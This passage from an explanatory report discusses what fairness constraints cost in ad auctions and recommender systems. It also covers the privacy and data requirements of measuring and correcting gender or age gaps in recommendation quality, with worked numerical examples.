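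Other studies of advertising found smaller losses. In *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019), an auction designed around fairness constraints lost little revenue, and advertisers reached a similar number of users. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) puts the loss of platform utility at a few percentage points at most. It finds that equality of opportunity causes the largest loss, whereas in Baumann's simulations platforms lost much more under statistical parity than under equality of opportunity. The ranking evidently depends on how the model represents users and advertisers, so a platform would have to estimate the losses for its own market.

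Rules that protect sellers or authors can also lower the value of what users see. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) shows that the loss depends on how much users' tastes differ. Suppose there are two papers, and every reader values the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. Treating the papers equally means recommending each half the time, and readers lose 44 per cent of the value they could have had. If half the readers have the opposite preferences, everyone can get their favourite while each paper is still recommended half the time, so readers lose nothing.

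In the theoretical worst case, the fairness rule especially harms new users, because the system doesn't know their tastes and assigns them the papers nobody else wants. In a prototype recommender for research preprints, users with little data did get poor recommendations, but on average the rule did not make this worse.

### The cost of knowing users' gender or age

Most fairness methods for gender or age require the operator to know those attributes for each user. Even methods that hide gender in the embeddings need this data, because the discriminator learns from users' actual genders. A service that has never asked for users' gender would have to start collecting it to use these methods. Deldjoo and colleagues explain that ignoring the attribute is not enough because it may already have shaped the rest of the data, as when a student's grades reflect family income.

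Asking users for demographic data creates a privacy risk and leaves gaps where people decline to answer. EU data protection law sets stricter conditions for ethnic origin, which is special category data, than for gender and age, which are ordinary personal data. Some platforms infer the data they lack. Meta took gender from users' profiles but estimated race from surname and postcode, and it added noise to its measurements to protect privacy.

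Errors in the group labels make gaps look smaller, provided the errors are unrelated to how well the system serves each person. If 80 per cent of the people labelled as women are women and 80 per cent of those labelled as men are men, the measured gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the real one, so a real gap of 0.05 would appear as 0.03. If a method added edges for everyone labelled as a woman, about a fifth of the people receiving them would be men.

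Measuring a gap takes much less data than correcting it. If individual NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men gives the gap a standard error of 0.007, which is small enough to detect a gap the size of LightGCN's on MovieLens (0.017). Showing that a method had halved that gap would take about 5,000 women and 5,000 men in each of two separate samples, one before and one after, or fewer if the same people were in both. An operator could use a sample of volunteers to compare base models without recording anyone else's gender, though volunteers may differ from other users. Re-ranking by gender requires a gender label for every user whose list it might change.
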